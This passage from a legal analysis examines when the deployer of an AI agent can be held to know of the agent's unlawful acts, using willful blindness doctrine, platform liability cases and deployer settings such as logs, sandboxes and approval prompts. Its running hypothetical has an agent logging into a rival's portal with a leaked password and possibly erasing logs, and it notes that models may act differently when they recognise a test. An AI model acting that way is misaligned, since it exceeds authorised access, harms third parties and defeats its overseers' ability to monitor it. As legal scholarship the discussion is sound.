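Even if an agent rarely breaks the law, it will very probably do so at least once over enough tasks. Suppose that an agent does something unlawful in 1 task out of 1,000, that the deployer knows this, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that 5,000 tasks are all lawful is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one unlawful act is therefore about 99.3%, and the expected number is five. The chance of at least one passes 50% at 693 tasks. At METR's lower rate for o3, 100 tasks would be enough to make at least one cheat slightly more likely than not.

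Unlike the expected number, the 99.3% depends on the assumption of independence. Agents that run on the same model with the same instruction tend to make the same mistakes, and a deployer rarely knows the true rate. In the table, the average stays at 1 in 1,000 and the expected number at five, and only the other assumptions change.

| What the deployer believes about 5,000 tasks | Chance of at least one unlawful act |
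| --- | --- |
| The tasks are independent and the rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% |
| The rate is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 1,000 | 50% |
| The tasks come in 100 batches of 50, and the agent behaves the same way throughout a batch | 9.5% |
| The agent either breaks the law in every task (a 1 in 1,000 chance) or never does | 0.1% |

So a prosecutor who relies on the arithmetic has to prove, beyond an average rate, that the deployer believed something close to the first row.

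A deployer who is practically certain that an agent will break the law during at least one of thousands of tasks may still be 99.9% confident, for each task, that it won't. An indictment normally charges particular acts. If it charges the login during task 3,217, the deployer thought that login very unlikely, which points toward acquittal, as does the Model Penal Code's exception for actual belief.

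### Why courts resist statistical knowledge

*Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (Simons 2012) distinguishes individualized knowledge from statistical knowledge. A driver has individualized knowledge if he goes through an intersection aware that he is likely to hit a particular pedestrian. The owner of a large construction company has statistical knowledge if he is aware that some workers will probably be hurt or killed over many projects. The law generally treats the driver as much more culpable than the owner. Simons finds this difference in treatment hard to explain, but defends a qualified version of it.

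Part of his defense is that if putting up one building with proper precautions is acceptable, putting up a hundred with the same precautions doesn't make the builder a knowing killer, even though deaths become nearly certain. The opposite rule would be arbitrary when applied to the agents. If ten companies each ran 500 of the 5,000 tasks, each would face a 39% chance of at least one unlawful act, so none would be practically certain of one. If one company then bought the other nine, the rule would treat it as knowing because of the merger, although the rivals whose portals were at risk would be no worse off.

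A second reason is that a charge of knowing wrongdoing leaves a jury little room to consider whether the risk was worth taking. Hospitals, carmakers and delivery companies can predict some injuries from past data, and most people think they should keep operating. Recklessness requires the risk to be unjustifiable, so it lets a jury weigh precautions and benefits. Judge Kozinski's answer to the FedEx argument in *Heredia* likewise depended on the odds for a particular package.

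Civil courts have faced the same question, because someone who is substantially certain that harm will follow can be liable for an intentional wrong. In *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997), a truck driver who had shared a cab with a smoker sued the cigarette maker for battery, which is intentional harmful contact. The federal court in Maryland dismissed the claim because the company may have known that smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, but did not know that it would reach any particular one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of civil law, similarly suggests limiting the substantial-certainty test to harm to a particular victim or a small class of people in one area.

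A serious objection to all this is that someone who plants a bomb on a crowded train knows people will die, even though he cannot name the victims. He differs from the builder because his single act concentrates the danger and nothing could justify it. A deployer might resemble either of them. If the wholesaler hands out 5,000 tasks over a year and checks a sample as it goes, it resembles the builder. If it releases all 5,000 with one command, having been told that about five will involve break-ins that a simple setting would prevent, a prosecutor can argue that the launch was a single act and that at least one break-in was practically certain to result. No rule requires the wholesaler to know which tasks will involve break-ins. The argument would be strongest under a statute that punishes causing a result, and weaker under one that punishes intentional access.

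### What the platform cases require

Websites and internet providers have argued for two decades about how much they must know about their users' wrongdoing to be liable for it. Courts in those cases distinguish general knowledge that a kind of wrong happens from specific knowledge of a particular wrong.

The fullest discussion is in the Second Circuit's *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010). The jeweler Tiffany sued eBay because sellers were offering fake Tiffany silver on its site. In two rounds of test purchases, Tiffany judged 73.1% and then 75.5% of the items counterfeit. The trial judge thought the tests were badly designed but accepted that a significant portion of the listings were fake and that eBay knew some were. eBay earned fees on the sales, but it also spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, ran a "fraud engine" with about 90 Tiffany-related keywords, and removed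 every listing that Tiffany reported.

Tiffany relied on the Supreme Court's test from *Inwood* (1982), which makes a supplier liable if it continues to supply "one whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. The Second Circuit emphasized the words "one whom" and required eBay to know "which particular listings are infringing or will infringe in the future", not just that counterfeiters used the site. The words "will infringe in the future" are useful to a prosecutor in an agent case because they show that judges can speak of knowing about a wrong before it happens, provided the wrong is specific.

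If three quarters of the Tiffany listings really were fake, then any listing picked at random was probably fake, which looks like a high probability about a specific item. The court didn't have to deal with this, because the tests were unreliable and the site carried a substantial number of genuine pieces. But general knowledge can still make a specific violation probable, and a deployer whose agent misbehaves in most runs cannot easily claim to know nothing about the next one.

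General knowledge can also be the first step toward willful blindness. The Second Circuit wrote that a service provider with reason to suspect infringement may not shield itself from learning of particular transactions "by looking the other way". The court did not find eBay willfully blind because eBay had acted on the reports it received. It contrasted eBay with a flea market operator who knew that the authorities had seized counterfeit goods there and did not investigate. "Reason to suspect" is a lower standard than the belief in a high probability that *Global-Tech* required a year later, so a court today would probably require more than general suspicion before expecting a deployer to investigate.

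The same court reasoned similarly in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). Federal copyright law protects a site that hosts users' material if, among other things, it has no actual knowledge of infringing material, is not aware of facts that make infringement apparent, and acts quickly once it learns of any. Viacom pointed to evidence that much of YouTube's traffic was unauthorized, including employees' estimates that 75 to 80% of streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that only knowledge or awareness of specific infringing items removes the protection. It added that willful blindness can show such knowledge but doesn't create a general duty to monitor, because the statute says protection doesn't depend on monitoring. It sent the case back because internal emails discussed particular clips, and the trial judge again ruled for YouTube. No comparable statute excuses the deployer of an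 agent from monitoring it, so that part of *Viacom* gives the wholesaler little help.

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a much worse wrong. Relatives of a man killed in the Islamic State's attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting terrorism, alleging that the companies had known for years that the group used their services. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies, reading aiding and abetting to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023) explains that, to be liable, the companies also had to have aided the attack that injured the plaintiffs, and that knowing terrorists were among their users did not connect them to it. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, feared that otherwise "ordinary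 merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods and services" (quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*). A company that sells agents to the public and knows only that some buyers misuse them is in much the same position as those merchants.

### *Cox v. Sony*

The Supreme Court went further on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 160,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing pirated music. It sent warnings and suspended some accounts but disconnected very few people, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. Because the notices identified particular accounts, Cox had a weak defense under the *Tiffany*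 test.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways, by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Thomas also wrote, "Mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient" (Broadband Breakfast, *Supreme Court Sides 9-0 With Cox in Copyright Case*, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. According to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*, she would have kept room for other fault-based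 liability from the common law.

Willful blindness hardly matters where *Cox* applies, because it only substitutes for actual knowledge, and under *Cox* even actual knowledge isn't enough for liability. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to reject the older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough. In 1984 the Supreme Court called the trademark test narrower than the copyright test, and the *Tiffany* judges relied on that remark, but the copyright test now appears to be the narrower one.

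The decision's reach beyond copyright is uncertain. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, points out that the copyright statute, unlike the patent statute, has no specific provision on contributory infringement, so the justices were setting the limits of a judge-made rule. Where Congress has made knowledge an element of an offense, *Cox* gives courts no reason to require intent instead. Even so, Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, can imagine the case "getting play in the disputes to come about errant AI actors", meaning systems that nobody designed to stray.

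A developer could use it that way, since developers sell a service that has many lawful uses and that other people direct. The wholesaler's position is different. eBay, Twitter and Cox each provided a service to someone else who chose to do wrong, whereas the wholesaler's own agent carried out the login in pursuit of the wholesaler's goal. If anything, the wholesaler resembles eBay's sellers. Only the narrower lesson about knowledge carries over from these cases, that awareness of a kind of wrong does not amount to awareness of each instance.

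### Five wholesalers

Small changes to the example can greatly affect whether the wholesaler meets the high-probability requirement. Suppose first that the agent has no passwords and reads public price lists, and that the wholesaler has heard only that agents sometimes do strange things. That general knowledge doesn't meet the requirement, even if the agent somehow breaks in.

Suppose the wholesaler instead gives the agent a file of 200 passwords, nearly all for its own accounts with suppliers. One is for a rival's portal, left by a former employee, and the wholesaler vaguely remembers that it might be there. The wholesaler would put the chance that the agent uses it at about 5%. That risk may be serious enough for recklessness, but it is not a high probability.

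In another version, the wholesaler knows that its rivals publish no prices and show them only to approved dealers who log in. The only rivals' passwords in the file came from a salesman who used to work for one of them. The wholesaler tells the agent to bring back that rival's prices by Friday. The agent has almost no lawful way to do this, so a wholesaler who thinks it competent must expect it to log in, and can be practically certain of this before the launch. The more capable the wholesaler believes the agent to be, the stronger the case against the wholesaler. The best defense is a sincere belief that the rival still allows the salesman's account to be used, because the wholesaler would then not know that consent was missing.

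In the bulk version, the wholesaler launches 5,000 price checks across hundreds of sites, knowing that 1 in 1,000 leads to an intrusion. It is nearly certain that about five intrusions will occur, but it does not expect one from any particular check. Under the reasoning in *Shaw* and *Tiffany*, it lacks knowledge of each intrusion, unless a court treats the whole launch as a single act.

In the last version, the agent has been running for a week and returns a spreadsheet with a column headed "dealer price" under one rival's name. The wholesaler knows that only approved dealers see those prices. If it sends the agent out again, it will find it hard to deny believing that the agent had logged in to that rival's portal. If the spreadsheet gave only an average across forty rivals, the wholesaler might be sure that the agent had entered someone's portal but unable to say whose. That should be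 enough for a criminal charge, because the owner's name is not an element of the intrusion offense, though a court that followed *Tiffany* closely might still ask which rival the wholesaler had in mind.

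## Deliberate steps to avoid knowing

A wholesaler that is almost sure its agent entered someone's portal meets only half of the *Global-Tech* test. The prosecutor must also show that the wholesaler took deliberate steps not to find out. Handing over the passwords was not such a step, because it had no effect on what the wholesaler could learn. A prosecutor could still easily present it to a jury as part of the same avoidance as the disabled approval prompts and the missing logs.

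### Power and information

Under the deliberate-avoidance requirement, a choice can count as avoiding a fact only if it makes the person less likely to learn that fact. One way to examine a setting is therefore to change only that setting and see whether the deployer would find out less.

Giving an agent unlimited permissions may be reckless, but it does not by itself hide what the agent does. Suppose the wholesaler gives the agent every password in the building, while the software records each page the agent opens and a manager reads the record every evening. If the agent enters the rival's portal at noon, the manager knows by night. The manager would learn no more about the agent's actions if the wholesaler took away all the passwords but one, because the record was already complete.

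Now suppose the wholesaler leaves the permissions alone but deletes each day's record before anyone reads it. The agent does what it did before, but the manager no longer hears about it. Muting an alert that fires when the agent logs in to a new site has the same effect, and so does telling staff not to read the transcripts or cancelling a planned test. In each case, the deployer blocks information it would otherwise have received.

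Simons gives destroying documents and telling another person not to inquire as examples of the affirmative steps to avoid knowledge that *Global-Tech* seems to require. The closest case to an order not to read transcripts is a patent suit against the phone maker HTC. According to the law firm report *Motiva v. HTC* (Jeffer Mangels, 2019), the plaintiff alleged that HTC had a policy of not reviewing other companies' patents and had told its employees to follow it. The federal court in Texas held that either allegation was enough to plead willful blindness. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss and had to accept the allegations as true, so it did not decide whether HTC had done either.

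Alexander Sarch's book on willful ignorance, *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), describes a case similar to a cancelled test. A chief executive suspects fraud in his company's emissions tests. His advisers offer a large internal investigation, but he declines because he wants the money for the new headquarters. He also orders them never to mention the matter to him again and to avoid discussing it with engineers who might know. Sarch treats all of this as willful ignorance. If the executive had only refused to pay for the investigation, he could have called it a decision about spending. The order not to discuss the matter is much harder to explain because it saves no money.

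A cancelled test of an agent raises a further difficulty, because it would have shown what the agent was going to do, which may count as a result rather than an existing fact. Simons reports that courts have not applied willful blindness to results, though he sees no reason in theory why they couldn't. His example is an arsonist who turns off the video feed from a house to avoid learning whether someone is likely to die in the fire. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the cancelled test concerned existing facts, such as whether the rival's password still worked and what the portal's terms said about outsiders.

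Permissions and information overlap at one point, because an agent with full access to a computer may be able to erase the logs stored on it. A deployer who knows this and grants the access anyway has knowingly risked losing the record. A rival's password in the file can also help to prove belief, but the prosecutor still needs other evidence to prove avoidance.

The timing of the avoidance matters too. A manager who reads the log and then deletes it already knows what happened, so the deletion is concealment, possibly a crime in itself, and willful blindness is not needed. Avoidance, like belief, must accompany the act, so deleting Tuesday's log on Wednesday comes too late for Tuesday's login. A rule that the manager set up before the launch to erase every log within the hour meets this requirement, because it was in force when the agent acted.

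### What each setting can prove

The table takes each setting on its own. Real cases will involve several at once, and a combination can prove more than its parts.

| Setting | What it can prove | Innocent explanations | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions: unlimited | The deployer accepted a wide range of possible harm, and perhaps expected the agent to use a particular password | The task needs broad access; the product offers no narrower choice | Recklessness |
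| Sandbox: switched off | The deployer accepted that mistakes could reach real systems | Sandboxes take work to configure and can block useful tasks | Recklessness |
| Approval prompts: switched off | The deployer gave up advance notice and the chance to stop an action | Fatigue; the default setting; trust in an automatic reviewer | Recklessness; willful blindness only if no other record exists and the deployer had a specific suspicion |
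| Approval prompts: approved unread | The information reached the deployer's screen | Habit; prompts that are too technical to understand | Usually neither; recklessness if the actions were obviously dangerous |
| Logs: never switched on | Little by itself | The default setting; storage costs; nobody thought of it | Usually neither |
| Logs: switched off, or deleted unread | The deployer thought about the record and got rid of it | A routine retention schedule; privacy rules | Willful blindness, if the deployer already suspected something |
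| Alerts: muted | The deployer knew what the alerts were about | Too many false alarms | Willful blindness if the deployer muted only the alerts about the suspected conduct; otherwise recklessness |
| Transcripts: staff told not to read them | The deployer wanted the information to stay unread | Confidential customer or employee data | Willful blindness, more strongly than any other setting |
| Pre-launch test: never planned | The deployer launched without knowing how the agent behaves | A low-stakes task; a trial by the developer | Recklessness or negligence |
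| Pre-launch test: planned, then cancelled | The deployer knew there was something to check | A deadline; the budget | Recklessness; willful blindness if the test would have revealed an existing fact |
| Instructions: vague | The deployer left the choice of methods to the agent | Ordinary delegation | Neither, unless the agent had no lawful way to succeed |

Vague instructions are in the last row because they are easy to mistake for avoidance. "Find out what our rivals charge" leaves the method open, but the wholesaler can still learn it afterwards by asking or by reading the log. Adding "and leave the method out of your report" is different, because its only purpose is to control what the wholesaler will read.

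People often go without a sandbox because it takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", since the user has to configure each new capability. Removing a sandbox can also leave no record of the agent's connections, if the program that supervised them was keeping the only list.

### Approving every prompt unread

How much a court should read into a deployer's approval settings depends partly on how other people use theirs. The best figures come from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from an earlier figure of 93%, but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again"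 for shell commands, text commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

Anthropic also tested people's attention by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and swapping one prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a product change to justify, but the drop over the session fits the other evidence about fatigue.

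Experience seems to make people delegate more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

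*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their own habits. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for internet access and connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files. It was 61% for at least one type among developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote, and 67% among the rest. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative, and the survey can't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. But it does show that a deployer can know about the dangers in general and still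 approve actions without close review, as most of the surveyed developers who knew of an incident often did.

Approval prompts are partly at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, traces 80 of them partly to users who had switched on automatic approval and 31 to prompts that told the user too little. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Michael and Roesner found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a second AI model that users can barely control. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. Three others were less attentive because they relied on a sandbox.

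Suppose the wholesaler leaves the prompts on, and an employee clicks "allow" on "Log in to the dealer portal at this address?" without reading it. The click is deliberate, but it only authorizes the login. The employee stays ignorant by not reading, and under the usual interpretation of *Global-Tech* a bare failure to read is probably not enough for willful blindness. The Seventh Circuit leaves room for a purely mental effort to avoid the truth, but the click doesn't show whether the employee dreaded what the next prompt contained or was on their sixtieth prompt of the morning. The surveys suggest that fatigued employees are much more common than fearful ones.

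A break in the employee's habit would be better evidence. In the Salerno survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, so people don't ignore all requests equally. If the employee questions deletions and sends back plans, but takes no more than half a second to approve any prompt that names a rival, the selective inattention needs an explanation. Clicking "don't ask again" on the first prompt that mentions the portal also needs one.

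The software may record that a user approved the login, and a prosecutor will use that record to argue that the wholesaler actually knew, without needing to prove willful blindness. Jurors who have never used an agent may find this persuasive, so the defense should show them the 13.6% figure.

### Logs that nobody switched on

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents do. Courts are unlikely to treat the mere absence of logs as avoidance, which would put the other 80% partway to willful blindness, and a case about mobile phones helps explain why.

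In the Ninth Circuit's *Luvdarts v. AT&T Mobility* (2013), a company that sold greeting-card messages sued four phone carriers because customers were forwarding the cards without paying. The carriers had never built a way to detect this on their networks, and Luvdarts argued that they were willfully blind. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit because Luvdarts had not alleged "active steps to avoid acquiring knowledge". At most, the carriers had been indifferent to the risk when they built and ran their networks, which is not enough for willful blindness. Luvdarts had sent them a 150-page list of its titles, but the list didn't identify which titles had been copied, by whom, or when.

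Judge Posner had reached a different result ten years earlier in the Seventh Circuit's *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), about a file-sharing service that encrypted its users' traffic. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *7th Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Shutting Down Aimster* (2003), the encryption prevented the operator from knowing which songs people copied, but the court held that this was no protection, because willful blindness is knowledge. Aimster never switched off a log, since it had built the service so that there was nothing to log. The difference from the phone carriers is that Aimster added something that kept the information out, while the carriers merely failed to add something that would have let it in. The operator also had strong reason to suspect what was happening, since its own tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples. (*Cox* has since replaced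 the copyright rule that both courts applied, but not what they held about avoidance.)

A wholesaler that switches off its software's logging should be treated differently from one whose software shipped with logging off, even if both have the same suspicion and end up with no logs. Switching logging off shows that the wholesaler thought about the record and preferred not to have it, while leaving the default alone shows nothing about what anyone thought. The default should therefore stop mattering once other evidence shows that preference. If the installer offers to turn on logging and the wholesaler replies that it would rather not have that in writing, the refusal should count the same as switching logging off.

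A duty to keep records would also change the answer, because the Seventh Circuit reasoned in *Macias* that failing to ask can amount to evasion when it violates a duty. The wholesaler also has less claim to indifference than the carriers did, since it is acting for itself and they were carrying strangers' messages. Still, in an opinion Simons quotes, the Seventh Circuit cautioned against going too far the other way, because the law does not expect every defendant "to act like Curious George", the inquisitive monkey of the children's books.

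Deployers can also strengthen their defense by acting on the reports they receive. When the game company Atari sued the online marketplace Redbubble, the Ninth Circuit (2023) found no willful blindness, given evidence that Redbubble had removed the listings Atari reported. A deployer that keeps no logs but investigates each specific complaint has a similar defense.

### Good reasons for not looking

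People sometimes have good reasons to stay ignorant. Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) assumes that a drug courier who won't look in the suitcase is culpable. It compares him with a defense lawyer who suspects that a client will lie on the witness stand and a doctor who suspects that a patient is exaggerating her pain to obtain drugs, neither of whom investigates. Hellman argues that both are justified, because the lawyer owes the client a defense and the doctor should normally trust her patients.

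This is a problem for two popular accounts of willful blindness. One says that the motive of escaping blame makes the person culpable. But the lawyer may stay ignorant for that same reason, since a lawyer who knows that testimony is false may not present it. The other treats willful blindness as a kind of recklessness, but the lawyer and the doctor see the same sort of risk as the courier and also go ahead. Hellman instead asks whether the decision to remain ignorant was itself justified, and the courier's was not.

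Hellman's test suits agents well because deployers often have a plausible reason for not looking. Suppose a pain clinic uses an agent to answer patients' email and forbids its staff to read the transcripts because they contain medical details. Confidentiality justifies keeping the receptionist out, but it doesn't obviously justify keeping everyone out, since the clinic could let one doctor read a sample or have a program search for particular actions without displaying the messages. The clinic's reason has to justify all the ignorance it chose. By contrast, the wholesaler's agent handles rivals' prices, and its transcripts contain very little that anyone has a duty to protect.

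Cost is a weaker reason, but it still counts. Reading every transcript of 5,000 tasks could take longer than doing the tasks by hand, whereas keeping the files costs almost nothing. A deployer can therefore reasonably cite cost for not reading them all, but usually not for refusing to keep them. Simons also discusses cases where the reason is almost good enough. In an example from Sarch, a drug company declines to study a danger to a few patients because the delay would keep the drug from many others. Sarch thinks this decision, even if wrong, is less culpable than selling the drug knowing that it will severely harm those few.

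Hellman's view is not the law, and courts would give these reasons different weight. In the First and Eleventh Circuits, where the motive must apparently be to avoid liability, a sincere concern for privacy should defeat a charge of willful blindness. The Ninth Circuit is less generous. The commentary to its *Deliberate Ignorance* instruction, quoting *Heredia*, notes that a judge may, but need not, tell jurors that a failure to investigate out of fear for one's safety was not deliberate. A storage budget would be hard to fit into that exception.

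Hellman's test also faces a practical objection. Almost any company can produce a privacy policy, and a jury would have to decide whether the policy was a good one. The policy's timing would help the jury decide, because a rule that applied to every system before anyone suspected the agent is more believable than one the wholesaler adopted for this agent the week its prices started to look too good.

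### When looking would have shown nothing

Another innocent reason for not knowing, according to Simons, is that finding out is impossible. A person who suspects something but has no way to confirm it may be reckless for going ahead, though they are not willfully blind. Deployers will be tempted to claim this excuse because nobody fully understands why an AI model does what it does.

The excuse rarely fits the facts, because the deployer only needs to know that the agent logged in to the portal, not why, and an ordinary log records the login even if the model's reasoning is opaque. The excuse is stronger before the launch, when the question is what the agent will do. If an agent misbehaves in 1 task out of 1,000, a trial of 100 tasks has only a 9.5% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 trial runs, too many for a wholesaler with 50 prices to check. Models can also behave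 differently when they recognize a test, as the blackmail experiments suggested. So skipping the trial would not normally be what kept the deployer from finding a rare fault.

Skipping a test run would have hidden a common behavior. In the version of the example where the agent cannot get the prices without the rival's password, a single run would probably have revealed the login. The deployer would also have no excuse if it picked an opaque product on purpose. If two agents cost the same and the wholesaler chose one because it never shows its steps, the purchase is itself a deliberate act, much like Aimster's encryption.

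The question is harder when a deployer cancels a test for fear of what it will show, but the test would have shown nothing. The two requirements in *Global-Tech* concern belief and deliberate action, not whether the check would have worked, so the deployer arguably meets both. But courts treat willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge, and it is odd to treat someone as knowing what nobody could have found out. No case seems to settle the point.

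### A formula for what a company could have learned

These cases all depend partly on how easy it would have been to find out. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to turn that into a number. He proposes that a company's knowledge of a fact should depend on how cheaply and reliably its systems could establish it, and gives each available procedure, such as a database search, a score between 0 and 1:

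score = (1 − error rate) × 1 ÷ (1 + cost ÷ reference cost)

The cost is usually the time the procedure takes. The reference cost is a benchmark for the situation, and a procedure that takes exactly that long loses half its score. The error rate combines the chances that the search misses the document, that an AI model misreports it, and that the final check fails. If those chances are 5%, 2% and 3%, and independent, the error rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 9.7%. The company's score for the fact is the score of its best procedure, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold that depends on the stakes.

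Perrier sorts the legal categories by what the company did with the procedure. If it ran a good one, it has actual knowledge. If it had a good one and failed to run it, it has constructive knowledge, which means the law treats it as knowing what it should have found out. It is willfully blind if it was aware of a high probability that a relevant fact was true, the procedure required almost no resources and was almost certain to be right, and it deliberately didn't run it. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm about transaction patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A search for them would take seconds, but a manager tells the compliance team to run no new searches until the next audit.

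The formula gives a sensible answer if the wholesaler has logs and won't search them. In other cases, its answer depends on what counts as available. The figures below are invented and use a reference time of one hour.

| Wholesaler's position | Best available check | Time | Error rate | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It keeps logs | Search them for the portal's address | 1 minute | 2% | 0.96 |
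| It keeps no logs, and only existing systems count | Set up a trial run with the same passwords | 2 hours | 30% | 0.23 |
| It keeps no logs, but switching them on counts | Switch them on and search after the next run | 2 minutes | 2% | 0.95 |

With the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in a simulation, the first and third wholesalers know and the second does not. Under the formula alone, a wholesaler would therefore benefit from getting rid of its logs. Perrier recognizes this problem and lists disabling a search index and hiding documents from company-wide search as signs of willful blindness. But to apply these signs, a court has to compute the score for the system as it was before the sabotage, or as it ought to have been. The formula leaves open the old question of switching logs off versus never switching them on. In one example, Perrier holds a bank responsible for a detection system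 that it could have built. In *Luvdarts*, on the related question of whether the carriers could supervise their users, the court considered only the systems they had.

The score also contains no term for suspicion. Perrier mentions awareness of a high probability in his description of willful blindness, but the formula measures only capacity. Janis, the landlord in *Giovannetti*, could have driven past his house in a few minutes and would score close to 1. A company with good logs would score high on thousands of facts it has no reason to wonder about. Husak and Callender, whose motive-based account Hellman criticizes, had already required in 1994 that the person neglect "reliable, quick, and ordinary measures" for learning the truth. They also required suspicion, good reason for the suspicion, and a wish to escape blame, and Perrier has formalized only one of these conditions.

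Even that part depends on the reference time used for scoring. In Perrier's simulation, two invented companies search 62 documents. Both complete the actual-knowledge task without error, the modern company in 2.06 seconds and the old-fashioned one in 5.90. They score 0.83 and 0.63, so a difference of less than four seconds means that the first company counts as knowing the fact and the second doesn't. The scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds. With a reference time of an hour, both companies would score more than 0.99.

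A low error rate can also be misleading. Suppose a program reads the transcripts of 5,000 price checks, five of which involve break-ins, and is right 98% of the time. It will probably flag all five, along with about 100 innocent ones. Any single flag is almost certainly a false alarm, so a deployer who saw only one would know very little. Someone who spent an afternoon reading all 105 flagged transcripts would find the break-ins, and a court should count that afternoon as part of the effort needed to find out.

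Finally, the formula doesn't account for reasons not to search. The pain clinic and the wholesaler might each take two minutes to search their agent's transcripts and get the same score, even though the clinic would be opening its patients' medical records and the wholesaler would be opening a list of prices.

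## Whether chosen ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge

Perrier's formula measures what a company could have found out, but the judges who developed the willful blindness rule cared about blame. A wholesaler that never saw the login did not know about it, so a court needs a reason to treat the wholesaler as if it did. The usual reason, given by the *Jewell* majority, is that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. Judges often rely on this claim, which legal theorists call the equal culpability thesis, but they seldom argue for it.

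### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some statutes require knowledge because people who know what they are doing are more to blame than people who only see a risk.
2. Someone who does the same act in willful ignorance is as much to blame as someone who knows.
3. If two people do the same act and are equally to blame, a court may punish them alike, even under a statute that requires knowledge.
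4. So a court may convict the willfully ignorant person under that statute.

Simons illustrates step 1 with two couriers. One is almost certain that a package contains drugs, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. If both carry it, the first is more to blame, having accepted a much higher risk of committing a crime. This is a problem for step 2, because a willfully ignorant person is usually less certain than a knowing one. Simons thinks a bad enough reason for staying ignorant can make up for the lower certainty. He models this on the kind of murder in which extreme indifference to life makes up for the lack of intent to kill.

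There is also a practical argument for the rule. Sarch (2019) points out in *Criminally Ignorant* that if ignorance always excused, people could benefit from a crime without risking conviction by staying oblivious. That is a good reason to punish the willfully ignorant, but it doesn't show that they deserve the same punishment as people who knew.

Step 2 also has to specify whom the ignorant person is as blameworthy as. Matching the least blameworthy person who could be guilty of the crime is not enough. Sarch imagines a secretary whose boss bullies her into knowingly helping with a fraud. She is guilty but not very culpable. A slightly careless accountant could easily be as much to blame, yet nobody would say that he knowingly aided a fraud. Sarch therefore compares two people who are identical except that one knows the fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. The wholesaler's counterpart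 has the same agent, the same passwords and the same wish to see a rival's prices, but knows that the agent is in the portal without permission.

### Couriers and organizers

*Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, by the philosophers Husak and Callender, is one of the fullest attacks on the thesis that willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. They accept that the willfully ignorant are culpable, and that some of them do know the fact, since strong enough evidence can amount to knowledge even without checking. Those who don't know may be less culpable than knowers, equally culpable or even more culpable, depending on the details. They also say that nobody has an adequate theory for measuring degrees of culpability, so writers on both sides are relying on intuition.

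Husak and Callender also doubt that the degree of belief matters as much as the Model Penal Code assumes. In their example, a stranger offers two American tourists $100 each to carry a suitcase home but won't say what is in it, and they refuse. He then offers each of them a suitcase and promises that one of the two is empty, without saying which, and they accept. Each tourist now thinks the chance of carrying drugs is at most 50%, and with a third tourist and a second empty suitcase it would be at most a third. Husak and Callender think the tourists are still willfully ignorant, because they have good reason to be suspicious and choose not to look. Under *Global-Tech*, tourists who put the chance at a third would probably go free. A deployer could similarly spread a dubious job over many sites, which would lower the odds of wrongdoing at each site but leave the job just as dubious. Husak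 and Callender accept, though, that at some point the odds are too low to justify suspicion.

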